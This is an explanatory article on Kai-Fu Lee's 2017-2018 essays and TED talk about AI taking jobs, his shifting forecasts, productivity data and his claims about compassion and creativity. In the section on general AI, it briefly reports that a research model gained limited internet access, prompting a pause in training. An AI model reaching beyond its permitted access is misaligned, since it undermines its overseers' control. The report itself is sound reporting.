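# Kai-Fu Lee's 2017–2018 op-eds and TED talk on AI, jobs and human compassion

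## Who is Kai-Fu Lee, and what did he publish about AI and work?

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist and venture capitalist. Between June 2017 and September 2018, he published a series of short essays and gave a TED talk about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. He argued that AI would take over a large share of routine work and that the profits would be concentrated in a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. He thought governments should use part of that money to support displaced workers and to pay for work built on care for others. He addressed a different audience each time and changed parts of the argument along the way. His book *AI Superpowers*, published on 25 September 2018, covers the argument at greater length.

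### From speech recognition to venture capital

Lee was born in Taipei in 1961, moved to the United States as a boy and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His thesis described Sphinx, a program that turned speech into text. The Computer History Museum's *Kai-Fu Lee*, a short biography, credits him with the first system that combined a large vocabulary with the ability to follow continuous speech, without pauses between words, and to recognize speech from people whose voices were not used in training. Sphinx relied on a statistical method called the hidden Markov model, which treats the sounds a speaker intends as a hidden sequence. It estimates from many recordings how likely each sound is to produce a given stretch of audio, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording.

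Lee described this work in *We Are Here To Create* (2018), a conversation in the online magazine Edge. The first generation of AI researchers tried to write down human reasoning as "if, then, else" rules, but found that the world needed too many of them. Lee belonged to a second generation, which gave the computer samples and let it learn the patterns. Results improved for about a decade and then flattened. According to Lee, the methods had been sound all along (Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks across the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon), but researchers lacked data and computing power. This history shapes what he later wrote about jobs. If the science already exists, the pace of change depends on how fast companies apply it, and by then Lee's business was applying it.

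Lee led speech research at Apple from 1990 to 1996, spent two years at Silicon Graphics, and in 1998 founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, later called Microsoft Research Asia. Many of the people who went on to run AI at Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba trained there. He was president of Google China from 2005 to 2009, then founded Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing firm that buys stakes in young Chinese technology companies. The firm manages $1.7 billion according to the speaker biography for his TED talk, *How AI can save our humanity* (2018), and nearly $2 billion according to Edge, which lists AI and autonomous vehicles among the areas where it invested early. In April 2018, the month of the talk, Sinovation raised another $500 million. In 2023 Lee founded 01.AI, which builds large language models.

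Lee therefore stood to profit from the automation he warned about. He disclosed this in his first op-ed, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, where he asks readers to imagine how much a lender could gain by issuing 30 million loans a year with almost no staff, and adds in brackets that his own firm has invested in such a lender. A few weeks later, he named the company, Smart Finance, in *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*. He was less forthcoming in MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won’t destroy jobs* (2018), where he calls it "unbelievably selfish" of AI experts to deny that the problem exists but does not mention his own holdings alongside the charge.

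It is unclear which way this interest would bias Lee. A fund that owns AI start-ups benefits when people believe that software will soon replace loan officers and that China has caught up with the United States. It also benefits when people dismiss dangerous superintelligence as science fiction, as Lee did. But he also recommended high taxes on successful AI companies, which would reduce the fund's returns. His stake is perhaps best treated as a reason to want outside evidence for his claims about his own investments. For example, Lee writes that Smart Finance lost money at first, but that its rate of bad loans "dropped dramatically" once it had enough data, though he gives no default rate from before or after. He also writes that it now decides in seconds, and more accurately than a loan officer who takes hours.

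### What AI could do in 2017

Lee mostly used "AI" to mean deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data to predict or decide. A neural network is, roughly, a very large set of adjustable numbers. To build a loan model, engineers feed it past applications whose outcomes they know, compare its guesses with what the borrowers did, adjust the numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* explains why the result can outperform a loan officer, who looks at a few strong indicators, such as income and credit score. The program can also weigh thousands of weak ones, perhaps including which web browser the applicant uses or how often they buy groceries, which together predict default rather well even though each is nearly useless alone.

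Such a system was narrow AI, which performed well within one domain but not outside it. Lee contrasted it with general AI, which could handle the range of intellectual tasks people can, and he saw no known way to engineer that. In 2017, narrow systems were already good at ranking search results and recommending products, and Lee considered them better than the average person at recognising faces and transcribing speech. He said in early 2018 that speech-to-speech translation had reached the standard of an amateur interpreter, good enough for travel.

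AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, brought all this to public notice by beating two champions at the board game Go. It beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, three games to none. DeepMind had trained one network on the games of strong human players to suggest promising moves and another to judge who was winning, then improved both by having the program play against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and Kai-Fu Lee wrote in MIT Technology Review that it was better than every earlier version within 40 days. According to an essay on the open textbook platform Pressbooks, he called the effect of the Ke Jie match in China the country's "Sputnik Moment". His first op-ed on AI and work appeared about a month after that match.

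Lee asked his readers to imagine the same rate of improvement in customer service, telemarketing and truck driving, but he gave too little support for that step. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows. Lending is fairly similar, since every loan is eventually repaid or not. A conversation with an angry customer has no such clear result, and in 2017 it was uncertain how far the method would extend to that kind of work.

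Lee was also imprecise about dates. In the Blueprint essay he calls deep learning "a 2010 invention", while in the TED talk he says three North American scientists discovered it about ten years before the talk. He gives a better account in the Edge conversation, where he traces the approach through decades of unfashionable work by Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

### The argument about jobs before Lee joined it

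People had worried about machines taking jobs long before Lee wrote about it. Within days of his first op-ed, *The Real Threat of AI*, a post on the University of Pennsylvania linguistics blog Language Log, compared it with a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener had called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. The post judged Wiener premature and Lee more plausible, though it expected the climb to be "somewhat steeper and slower" than Lee did. A year earlier, Naím's (2016) column *As Robots Take Our Jobs, Guaranteed Income Might Ease the Pain* had opened by asking readers whether a passage about jobs lost to machines came from 1961, 1987 or the previous week.

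Universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement, became prominent as a remedy around 2017. At Harvard in May 2017, Mark Zuckerberg spoke in favour of exploring it, and Elon Musk also backed it. Project Syndicate's *The Pie-in-the-Sky UBI* had already argued that year that the jobless future of Silicon Valley's "conventional wisdom" had not arrived, and that planning for it distracted from workers' current problems.

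The number most often quoted in this debate is that 47% of US employment is at high risk of computerisation. It comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Together with a group of machine learning specialists, they read official descriptions of the tasks in 70 occupations and labelled each occupation by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those 70, using nine measures of how much an occupation requires abilities they considered hard for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne counted as high risk.

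The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations that computers might in principle take over. Frey and Osborne did not specify a period, suggesting perhaps a decade or two, and said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be lost. That would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, which they left out of the calculation, along with any new jobs that might appear. They also scored whole occupations, but each job consists of many tasks, and a computer that can do half the tasks in every job would not necessarily eliminate half the jobs.

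Writers who repeated the figure dropped most of these qualifications. Lee wrote in July 2017 that "an Oxford study postulates" that AI "will replace half of human jobs", although the study covered only the United States and estimated how many jobs were exposed, not how many would be lost. That October, an introduction to one of his essays on the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, *李开复华盛顿邮报专栏* (2017), cited an Oxford study for the claim that robots would replace nearly half of American jobs within ten years. The essay itself makes a similar ten-year prediction for all jobs. The English text that 36Kr reproduced gives no source for this prediction, while in the version that the magazine Noema now carries, Lee calls it his own estimate.

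### The pieces in order

Lee wrote that October essay, *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, for The WorldPost, a joint venture of The Washington Post and the Berggruen Institute. 36Kr published the Chinese translation on 17 October 2017 and said the original had appeared the day before, so the essay came out before the MIT Technology Review piece and the TED talk. In June 2017 Lee had recommended a basic income with conditions attached. Less than four months later he was telling Silicon Valley that cash alone would not be enough, and he maintained that position in the later pieces.

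| Date | Outlet | Piece | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2017 | The New York Times | *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* | The pressing danger is mass unemployment beside concentrated wealth, and most countries outside the US and China will lack the AI profits to pay for a remedy. |
| 12 July 2017 | Wired | *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence* | Machines should do the repetitive work while people move into jobs that rest on love, a view Lee reached through serious illness. |
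| About 16 October 2017 | The WorldPost | *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* | Displaced workers need new occupations and a new work ethic as well as subsistence. |
| 21 February 2018 | MIT Technology Review | *Tech companies should stop pretending AI won’t destroy jobs* | Rivalry between the US and China makes rapid automation unstoppable, and the industry should admit what it will do to jobs. |
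| 26 March 2018 | Edge | *We Are Here To Create* | If machines can do routine work, routine work cannot be the reason people exist. |
| April 2018 | TED, Vancouver | *How AI can save our humanity* | AI will take routine jobs, and society must create "jobs of compassion" to replace them. |
| 14 September 2018 | The Wall Street Journal | *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* | Governments should pay a stipend for care work, community service and education in place of a universal basic income. |

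The Wall Street Journal essay is adapted from *AI Superpowers* and appeared eleven days before the book. TIME published another essay by Lee in January 2019.

The pieces differ in tone more than the table shows. The Times op-ed is largely about political economy, and its gloomiest passages concern poor countries that might have to live on subsidies from Washington or Beijing. The Wired essay, published eighteen days later, hardly mentions taxes or geopolitics and focuses on Lee's regrets as a workaholic father. The TED talk combines both tones and opens with the birth of his daughter in 1991, when he nearly left the delivery room to present his work to Apple's chief executive. The talk's proposal is warmer and vaguer than the one in the Times.

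### How far the pieces travelled

Lee largely distributed the Chinese versions of his essays himself. Sinovation translated the WorldPost essay and posted it on its WeChat account, and 36Kr republished that post with permission, adding links to Chinese versions of the Times and Wired pieces. Sinovation's website also hosts a full translation of the Wall Street Journal essay. According to his TED biography, Lee had more than 50 million followers on social media, so he could bring an American newspaper column to Chinese readers without a Chinese newspaper's help. This is good evidence that the essays circulated in Chinese, but weaker evidence that Chinese editors sought them out.

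In English, other people did more to spread Lee's argument. Nathan Gardels, the editor of The WorldPost, led his weekly survey, *Whoever Dominates AI Will Put Their Stamp On The Social Order*, with Lee's essay and paired it with an article by John Markoff, who feared there would be too few people to care for the old. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial intelligence will result in loss of jobs* (2018) excerpted the Wall Street Journal essay for readers who follow corporate conduct. WBUR (2018), a public radio station in Boston, interviewed Lee just before the book was published.

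Teachers also used the pieces. A page on the University of Rochester's computer science site reproduces Lee's Times op-ed. H2O's *A Blueprint For Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a free online casebook, includes the Wired essay as a reading, with a question for students about how machines can work with people rather than against them. Academic English UK's *How can A.I save humanity* is a listening lesson based on the TED talk for upper-intermediate to advanced learners of English.

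The talk probably reached the most people. Its recording went online on 13 August 2018, and translators produced versions in French, Japanese and Central Kurdish, among other languages. The recording had 3,583,197 views by January 2020, according to TED's data.

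## How many jobs did Lee say AI would take, and what has happened since?

Lee's first op-ed on AI and work describes how AI would take jobs but gives no figure for how many. The percentages appear in his interviews and later essays.

### From one decision to a whole job

The process starts with a narrow system like the loan model, trained on data from one domain to make one kind of decision for one goal, such as profit. Lee compared it to a "spreadsheet on steroids". Once the software makes that decision better than a person, the company can use it on the next million applications at little cost, whereas handling them with people would require many more loan officers. The company then stops paying people to make the decision, and jobs that consist mostly of making it disappear. Lee expected office workers to lose their jobs first, including bank tellers, customer service staff, telemarketers,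 paralegals and radiologists, followed by factory workers, builders and drivers as similar software came to control robots and vehicles.

His example was Smart Finance, the lender his firm had backed. In July 2017 he expected it to make about 30 million loans that year, more than any bank that he knew of. *Fintech startup builds 'data detective' to assess loans* (Dai, 2017) described how the company's app, Yongqianbao, chose borrowers. Many applicants were paid in cash and had no credit history, so the company looked for weak signals, such as how often they charged their phones and whether their contacts returned their calls. It claimed to have found more than 1,200 such signals. About 40,000 borrowers a day either repaid or failed to repay, and the company used the results to adjust its model.

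The results came quickly because the loans were small and short-term. AI Ecosystem's *Yongqianbao Company* lists amounts of 500 to 5,000 yuan (about $75 to $750) for 7 to 30 days. A mortgage lender might wait years to learn as much. Many of the customers would never have seen a bank's loan officer, and the chief executive, Jiao Ke, gave waitresses as an example. Smart Finance therefore shows that software could make small lending decisions cheaply, but is much weaker evidence that software was displacing loan officers.

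Lee's figure of 30 million is hard to reconcile with the company's monthly volumes. Jiao spoke in March 2017 of 1.2 million a month, apparently meaning loans, and Dealroom's *Yongqianbao*, a machine-written company profile, gives 1.5 million for December. Those rates amount to 14 to 18 million a year. Reaching 30 million would have required an average of 2.5 million a month, so lending would have had to peak far above both figures between those months.

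Investors were still enthusiastic that spring. Liu (2017), in *China personal lending platform Yongqianbao raises $68m*, named Sinovation among the participants in the new round. On 1 December, Chinese regulators issued rules for "cash loans", which Han Kun Law Offices' *New Cash Loan Rules Issued, a Deathblow to the Industry?* (2017) explained to clients. Lenders needed a licence, and they had to count all fees together with interest towards the legal ceiling, which was 36% a year according to Caixin Global's *Fintech Focus* (2018). That is a severe limit for very short loans, because a fee of 30 yuan on a two-week loan of 1,000 yuan comes to about 78% a year.

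The regulators also told lenders to be careful with data-driven risk models. Han Kun's lawyers read this as a response to platforms that advertised extremely low rates of bad loans, and noted that some platforms induced borrowers to repay one loan with another. Default rates can stay low for as long as borrowers can find the next loan. The lawyers did not name Smart Finance, so this does not show that it did the same, but it is a reason to be cautious about Lee's claim that its bad loans fell because the AI had learned. The company's spokeswoman, Carrie Fang, was more modest than Lee. She said of its credit rating system that "there is still a long way to go", in a New York Times report reproduced in Dailymotion's *China’s New Lenders Collect Invasive Data and Offer Billions. Beijing Is Worried*.

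Dealroom, citing the data firm PitchBook, lists the company as out of business by May 2019. It gives no cause, though the timing fits the new rules. If the listing is right, Lee's main example of an AI that had replaced loan officers closed within two years of his essay. Its software may have worked well, but a business also needs permission to operate and a price that customers can legally pay, and Lee's account of displacement leaves out both.

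### Why Lee expected few new jobs

Employment had recovered after earlier machines destroyed jobs, but Lee thought AI was different because those machines had also created work. Factories broke an artisan's craft into simple steps and hired people for each step. Computers replaced assistants who used paper with assistants who used computers. Lee argued that when AI takes over a task, it often does so completely, "without creating new jobs or tasks".

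This may be true of a single company but a poor guide to the whole economy. If lending becomes cheaper, borrowers or shareholders have more money to spend on other things, which somebody has to provide. Even Smart Finance had new kinds of work, since nearly 15% of its staff were data scientists, though a former bank teller was unlikely to get one of those jobs. Lee had softened his position by 2020, when *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch* predicted that AI would create jobs "we cannot even conceive of yet".

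Lee answered the optimists most directly in MIT Technology Review, though his replies contain little that a reader could check. Some optimists expected employers to automate only parts of jobs and move staff elsewhere in the company. Lee replied that even if this happened, it "won't stop the inevitable". Others pointed out that every previous technology had created jobs, and he called it dangerous to assume AI would too.

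Lee also responded to the argument that a person working with AI would outperform either alone. Klein (2017), in *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*, reported that the computer scientist Daniela Rus and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had made a similar case at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference where Lee also spoke. Lee accepted the argument for doctors and lawyers, but said most jobs are routine and stay within one domain, where AI beats the human "by a large margin". Researchers could test that claim about what jobs consist of, but Lee gave no count. He also did not explain how this applied to radiologists, who are doctors and whom he had listed eight months earlier among the people software would replace.

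### The forecasts and what they count

Lee's figures measure different things and apply to different years, though they sound alike and news reports often treated them as one prediction.

| Date | Occasion | Forecast | What it counts | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | CNBC interview | 50% within 10 years | Jobs replaced | 2027 |
| June 2017 | New York Times op-ed | No figure | Jobs lost | No date |
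| July 2017 | Wired essay | Half | Jobs replaced | No date |
| October 2017 | WorldPost essay | Roughly half within a decade | Jobs that disappear | 2027 |
| 1 November 2017 | Talk at MIT | 50% in 10–15 years | Tasks AI can do | 2027–2032 |
| 13 November 2017 | CNBC interview | Half within a decade | Jobs taken over | 2027 |
| February 2018 | MIT Technology Review essay | Half, "soon" | Tasks AI can do better | No date |
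| January 2019 | 60 Minutes interview | 40% in 15 years | Jobs replaced | 2034 |
| 2020 | New York Times essay | 40–50% by 2033 | Jobs AI will be able to do | 2033 |
| March 2024 | Fortune forum, Hong Kong | The 2017 forecast is "uncannily accurate" | Jobs displaced | 2027 |
| December 2026 | Fortune conference, Macau | More than 40% | Jobs displaced | No new date |

Lee made two different forecasts in November 2017, the first about tasks and the second about whole jobs. At MIT, Klein reports, he predicted that AI could do half of current job tasks in 10 to 15 years. Twelve days later he told CNBC that AI would take over half of all jobs within a decade, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs*.

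Suppose two clerks each spend half their day entering invoices and half chasing late payers. Software that enters invoices can do 50% of their tasks. Their employer might dismiss one clerk and have the other chase payments full time, keep both and chase more payments, or change nothing because the software costs too much to install. Half the jobs could go, or none, so Lee's 2020 version, about what AI "will be able to do", could come true without any layoffs.

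His numbers also varied within the same month. *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that Lee told 60 Minutes in January 2019 that AI would replace 40% of the world's jobs. That same week, Eurasia Review's *Half Of All Jobs To Be Obsolete In 15 years* reported that he predicted half over the same period. The gap of ten percentage points suggests that these were rough guesses, in which such a difference would not matter much. Lee never published a calculation alongside them in the short pieces.

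In 2024, with three years left in the 2017 forecast, an interviewer asked Lee whether it still held. Lee called it "uncannily accurate". His reason was that after generative AI arrived, everybody had come to believe "that is the correct pace" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). This is evidence about opinion, and Lee did not cite any count of jobs already lost.

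In his latest statement, on 2 December 2026, Lee said that 40% "would be a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents had advanced faster than he had predicted (Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). The interview compares this with his 2019 forecast, but "more than 40%" is not necessarily an increase from the 50% he predicted in 2017 and called accurate in 2024.

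### Was AI advancing as fast as Lee thought?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, thought AI was much further from transforming work than Lee did. His essay appeared in The New York Times five weeks after Lee's op-ed, and within days a blogger recommended it to balance Lee's view. New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) quotes the passage in which Marcus granted that AI had mastered Go and poker but said it still had "a long, long way to go". He wrote that robots fell over while opening doors, driverless cars often needed a human to intervene, and no machine could reliably read as well as an eleven- or twelve-year-old.

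He blamed deep learning, which finds patterns in raw data but has no theory of how the world works. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward* (The New York Times, 2017), he gave the example of his daughter, who knows that her reflection in a bowl of water is not really her. A deep learning system cannot make that distinction. He expected progress to require a new approach that combined patterns found in data with a theory of how the world works.

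Lee has so far been closer to right than Marcus about what AI can do. Language models built on deep learning now read and write far beyond the standard Marcus set. But in 2017 Lee expected thousands of separate systems, each trained on one domain for one goal. A language model instead learns from text on almost every subject, and a company can then use it for work that nobody specifically trained it to do. This should make displacement faster, since an employer no longer needs 30 million loan records before it can start automating work.

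### What the forecasts imply for productivity

The day after Lee's op-ed, the economist Dean Baker replied in CEPR's *Can We Get Some Real Intelligence to Talk About Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He argued that mass displacement is another name for "productivity growth". If machines do the work of millions of people, output per hour must rise, and the rise should appear in official statistics. US productivity had grown by 3.0% a year in its best periods, from 1947 to 1973 and from 1995 to 2005, and Baker noted that wages rose quickly and unemployment was low in those periods. Lee seemed to expect even faster productivity growth. Baker wrote that anyone who believed Lee should also accept Donald Trump's forecast of 3% economic growth, which many economists had ridiculed.

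Baker did not calculate the productivity growth rate implied by Lee's forecast because the op-ed contained no number, but the later versions make the calculation possible. If output stays constant and hours of work fall by a share c over n years, productivity must grow each year by (1/(1 − c))^(1/n) − 1.

| Fall in labour | Period | Growth needed at constant output | Growth needed if output also rises 2% a year |
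|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 7.2% a year | 9.3% a year |
| 50% | 15 years | 4.7% a year | 6.8% a year |
| 40% | 15 years | 3.5% a year | 5.5% a year |

Even the mildest of these exceeds the best sustained rates Baker cited. The required growth is about the same if displaced workers find equally productive new jobs, because output then rises instead of hours falling. The one exception is that people might move from well-measured work, such as processing loans, into work with low measured output, such as care. Average productivity could then grow slowly even as a great many people lost their jobs.

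US productivity growth has been respectable, at 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was faster in the third quarter, at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Output per hour rose about 0.9% in those three months, which would come to 3.6% if the same pace held for a year. In manufacturing, where Lee expected robots to displace factory workers, the annualised rate was only 0.3%. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes consistent growth since the pandemic and suggests that weak hiring may be holding it back.

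If productivity grows by 2.1% a year, it will take about 33 years to halve the labour needed for a given output. None of Lee's dated forecasts has fallen due yet. The first is due in April 2027, ten years after the interview reported in LondonLovesBusiness' *Robots to replace 50 per cent of jobs within 10 years* (2017), but for the United States it is already effectively wrong. If productivity had grown by 2.1% every year since 2017, it would now be about 21% higher, and it would have to rise by another 66% within roughly a year to match the loss of half of all jobs.

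The forecast of 40% by 2034 could still come true. On the same assumption about past growth, productivity would need to rise by about 5% a year from now on. The United States did not sustain that rate in any of the periods Baker cites, but it had no software then that could do a day's skilled work by itself.

### Jobs since 2017

The occupations Lee named have fared differently. US banks were already cutting tellers when he wrote, as customers moved to online banking, so a further decline is weak evidence of AI's effect. His prediction about radiologists has been the most clearly wrong so far. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, even though software could already detect many conditions on scans. Reading images is only part of what radiologists do, so automating that task does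 not automate the whole job.

Customer service fits Lee's account better. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers, to compare occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include customer service and software development, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison adjusts for problems that affect a whole company, but it cannot fully rule out other causes, such as technology firms having hired too many people during the pandemic. If AI is the cause, employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners, which is slower and less visible than the replacement Lee described.

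Lee expected driving jobs to last longer than many others. In February 2018 he told an American Uber driver that autonomous vehicles would take his job in 15 to 20 years, or between 2033 and 2038. For Chinese drivers he said about 10 years, perhaps 15, or between 2028 and 2033. A year later he told 60 Minutes that the disruption for people who drive for a living would come mostly in 15 to 25 years. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the forecast remains plausible. But it fits poorly with his forecast that half of all jobs would vanish by 2027, because most American drivers would still be working then.

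The US has not seen mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is roughly 0.1% of American jobs. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count excludes jobs they quietly leave unfilled. The true number could therefore be higher or lower, but it would have to be several hundred times larger than the count to approach Lee's 40%.

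These figures cover only the US, while Lee was usually talking about the world. They also cover the past, while the systems that surprised him are recent. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, projected in September 2026 that the US economy would lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million, Ganglani reports. The losses would equal more than a fifth of current employment, but McKinsey, unlike Lee, expects new jobs to outnumber those lost. About 11 million people might still have to change occupation, and McKinsey expects only about one displaced worker in seven to have a smooth path to a new job.

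## What did Lee think machines could not do, and is compassion a safe basis for work?

Lee expected machines to take half of all jobs, but he thought people would keep the rest because AI could not reason across domains, create or love. He made this case most fully in his April 2018 TED talk.

### The delivery room and the diagnosis

At eleven o'clock on 16 December 1991, Lee sat beside his wife, Shen-Ling, during a difficult twelve-hour labour and kept looking at his watch. If the baby did not arrive within an hour, he planned to leave and present his AI work to Apple's chief executive. Their daughter arrived at 11:30, so he did not have to choose. The presentation went well, and Apple announced the work at TED in 1992. Lee told the 2018 audience that he was still sorry for putting his work ethic before his family.

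He kept that work ethic for two more decades. As an investor he worked "996", from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, alongside the founders he funded. In September 2013 he learned he had stage-four lymphoma, and a scan showed more than 20 tumours. His father had died before Lee could tell him he loved him, his mother had dementia and no longer recognised him, and his children had grown up. During chemotherapy he read Bronnie Ware's book about the regrets of dying people and concluded that nobody wished they had worked harder. After the cancer went into remission, he cut his hours and moved closer to his mother. Lee wrote in the Blueprint essay that he also asked forgiveness of people he had offended years before.

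Lee concluded that losing meaning is worse than losing a job. In his account, the Industrial Age taught people that they exist to work, so a government could replace their wages and still leave them without a purpose. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he predicted depression, substance abuse and suicide among people who received money but had no work.

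Evidence suggests that unemployment hurts people in ways that money does not repair. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, followed German men over several years and found that losing work lowered their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain. Lee's own illness is weaker evidence. He regretted giving too much of his life to a job and had a venture fund to return to, whereas a dismissed call-centre worker has no job and probably nothing similar to go back to. It is also a little odd that Lee proposes turning love into work after arguing that people exist to love rather than to work. His reason seems to be practical, since people who grew up with the old work ethic will still want an occupation.

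### Four kinds of work

The talk ends with a two-axis chart. One axis runs from routine optimisation to creativity or strategy, and the other shows how much compassion a job needs. The slides for a similar lecture by Lee, *The Era of AI*, put job names on the chart.

| Creativity or strategy | Compassion | Example | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Telesales | AI |
| High | Low | Scientist | A person, with AI as a tool |
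| Low | High | Carer for the elderly | AI does the analysis and a person adds warmth |
| High | High | Public relations or marketing director | A person, making use of AI |

Lee's best example of people and machines sharing work is the "doctor of love" in the Blueprint essay. He imagines a diagnostic program ten times more accurate than human doctors, and a patient who does not want it to tell him he has a 70% chance of dying within five years. A person delivers the news instead, stays as long as the patient needs and visits at home. The program follows their conversation and adjusts the treatment. Because each patient gets more time, there would be far more of these doctors than there are doctors today. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that they might need only four years of training, like nurse practitioners, which he said would bring the cost of health care "way down".

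Some of the details are troubling. Lee would have the doctor encourage patients by telling them that he had the same cancer and survived, "so you can too". A patient can learn very little about his own chances from one survivor's story, and it could mislead someone deciding on treatment. The saving also depends largely on paying the new doctors less than the old ones.

### General AI

Lee was most confident that general AI was far off. In his first op-ed, which Sinovation Ventures reprints, he called questions about it "not pressing" because they concerned situations that might not arise "for hundreds of years, if ever". In Edge he said it might happen in "a hundred or a thousand years" and called the dystopian talk nonsense. He reasoned that AI researchers had made one breakthrough on the scale of deep learning in sixty years. Companies were applying it at an exponential rate, but general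 AI would need new breakthroughs, and nobody could expect those to arrive at that rate.

This is a good argument against assuming that general AI is near, but it doesn't show that general AI is far away. If breakthroughs are unpredictable, one could come early. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, twelve days before Lee's op-ed appeared.

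Even a distant danger can deserve early work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, few people would suggest waiting. Uncertainty about the date is another reason to start early, because the problem could arrive sooner than expected. Lee could reply that job losses were more certain and that public attention is limited. That would justify giving more attention to job losses, but it would hardly justify ignoring the more distant danger.

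Lee also made general AI seem more remote by including self-awareness, feelings and desires in his definition, along with common sense and knowledge of many domains. A system with only common sense and broad knowledge could still be dangerous or take a great many jobs.

By December 2026 AI has gone a long way towards those two. One model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a tenancy dispute. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. A system that fails more than half of such projects cannot yet do everything people can, but "hundreds of years" now looks badly wrong. Control has also become a practical concern, though Lee wrote in 2017 that AI systems "remain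 strictly under human control". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Creativity and strategy

In the TED talk, Lee said that "AI can optimize but not create". He meant that a person has to give the program a goal, and the program then searches for the best way to reach it. In his TIME essay *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood*, Lee (2019) concluded that AI "cannot invent, like scientists, novelists and artists can".

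Mathematics has since become the clearest counterexample. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Disproving it meant showing that some polyhedra lack such paths, and nobody had managed to find any. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, counted the conjecture among the field's two big open problems.

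Lee could say that this is still optimisation, because people posed the problems and a proof is either right or wrong, just as a game of Go has a winner. But mathematicians spend years on problems that other people posed, and Lee counted scientists among the safe creative jobs. If optimisation can produce a proof they could not find, the distinction no longer helps to predict whose work is safe. Novels are a harder case, because no proof checker can verify that a chapter works.

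Lee defended a narrower version of the claim at Peking University in August 2026. He said AI could not have come up with the iPhone, the reusable rocket or ChatGPT because no data suggested they were worth trying, according to *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑”* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. This version moves the human advantage from making things to deciding what to make. It may be true, but very few people have jobs in which they decide what to make.

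He has changed his mind more openly about strategy. The TIME essay listed strategic work by executives, diplomats and economists as one of four types of job that were "not at risk at all", because he thought it was beyond an AI trained on a single domain. In December 2026 he told Ganglani that the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", including analysis, brainstorming and strategy. Language models are not confined to one domain, so his original reason no longer holds.

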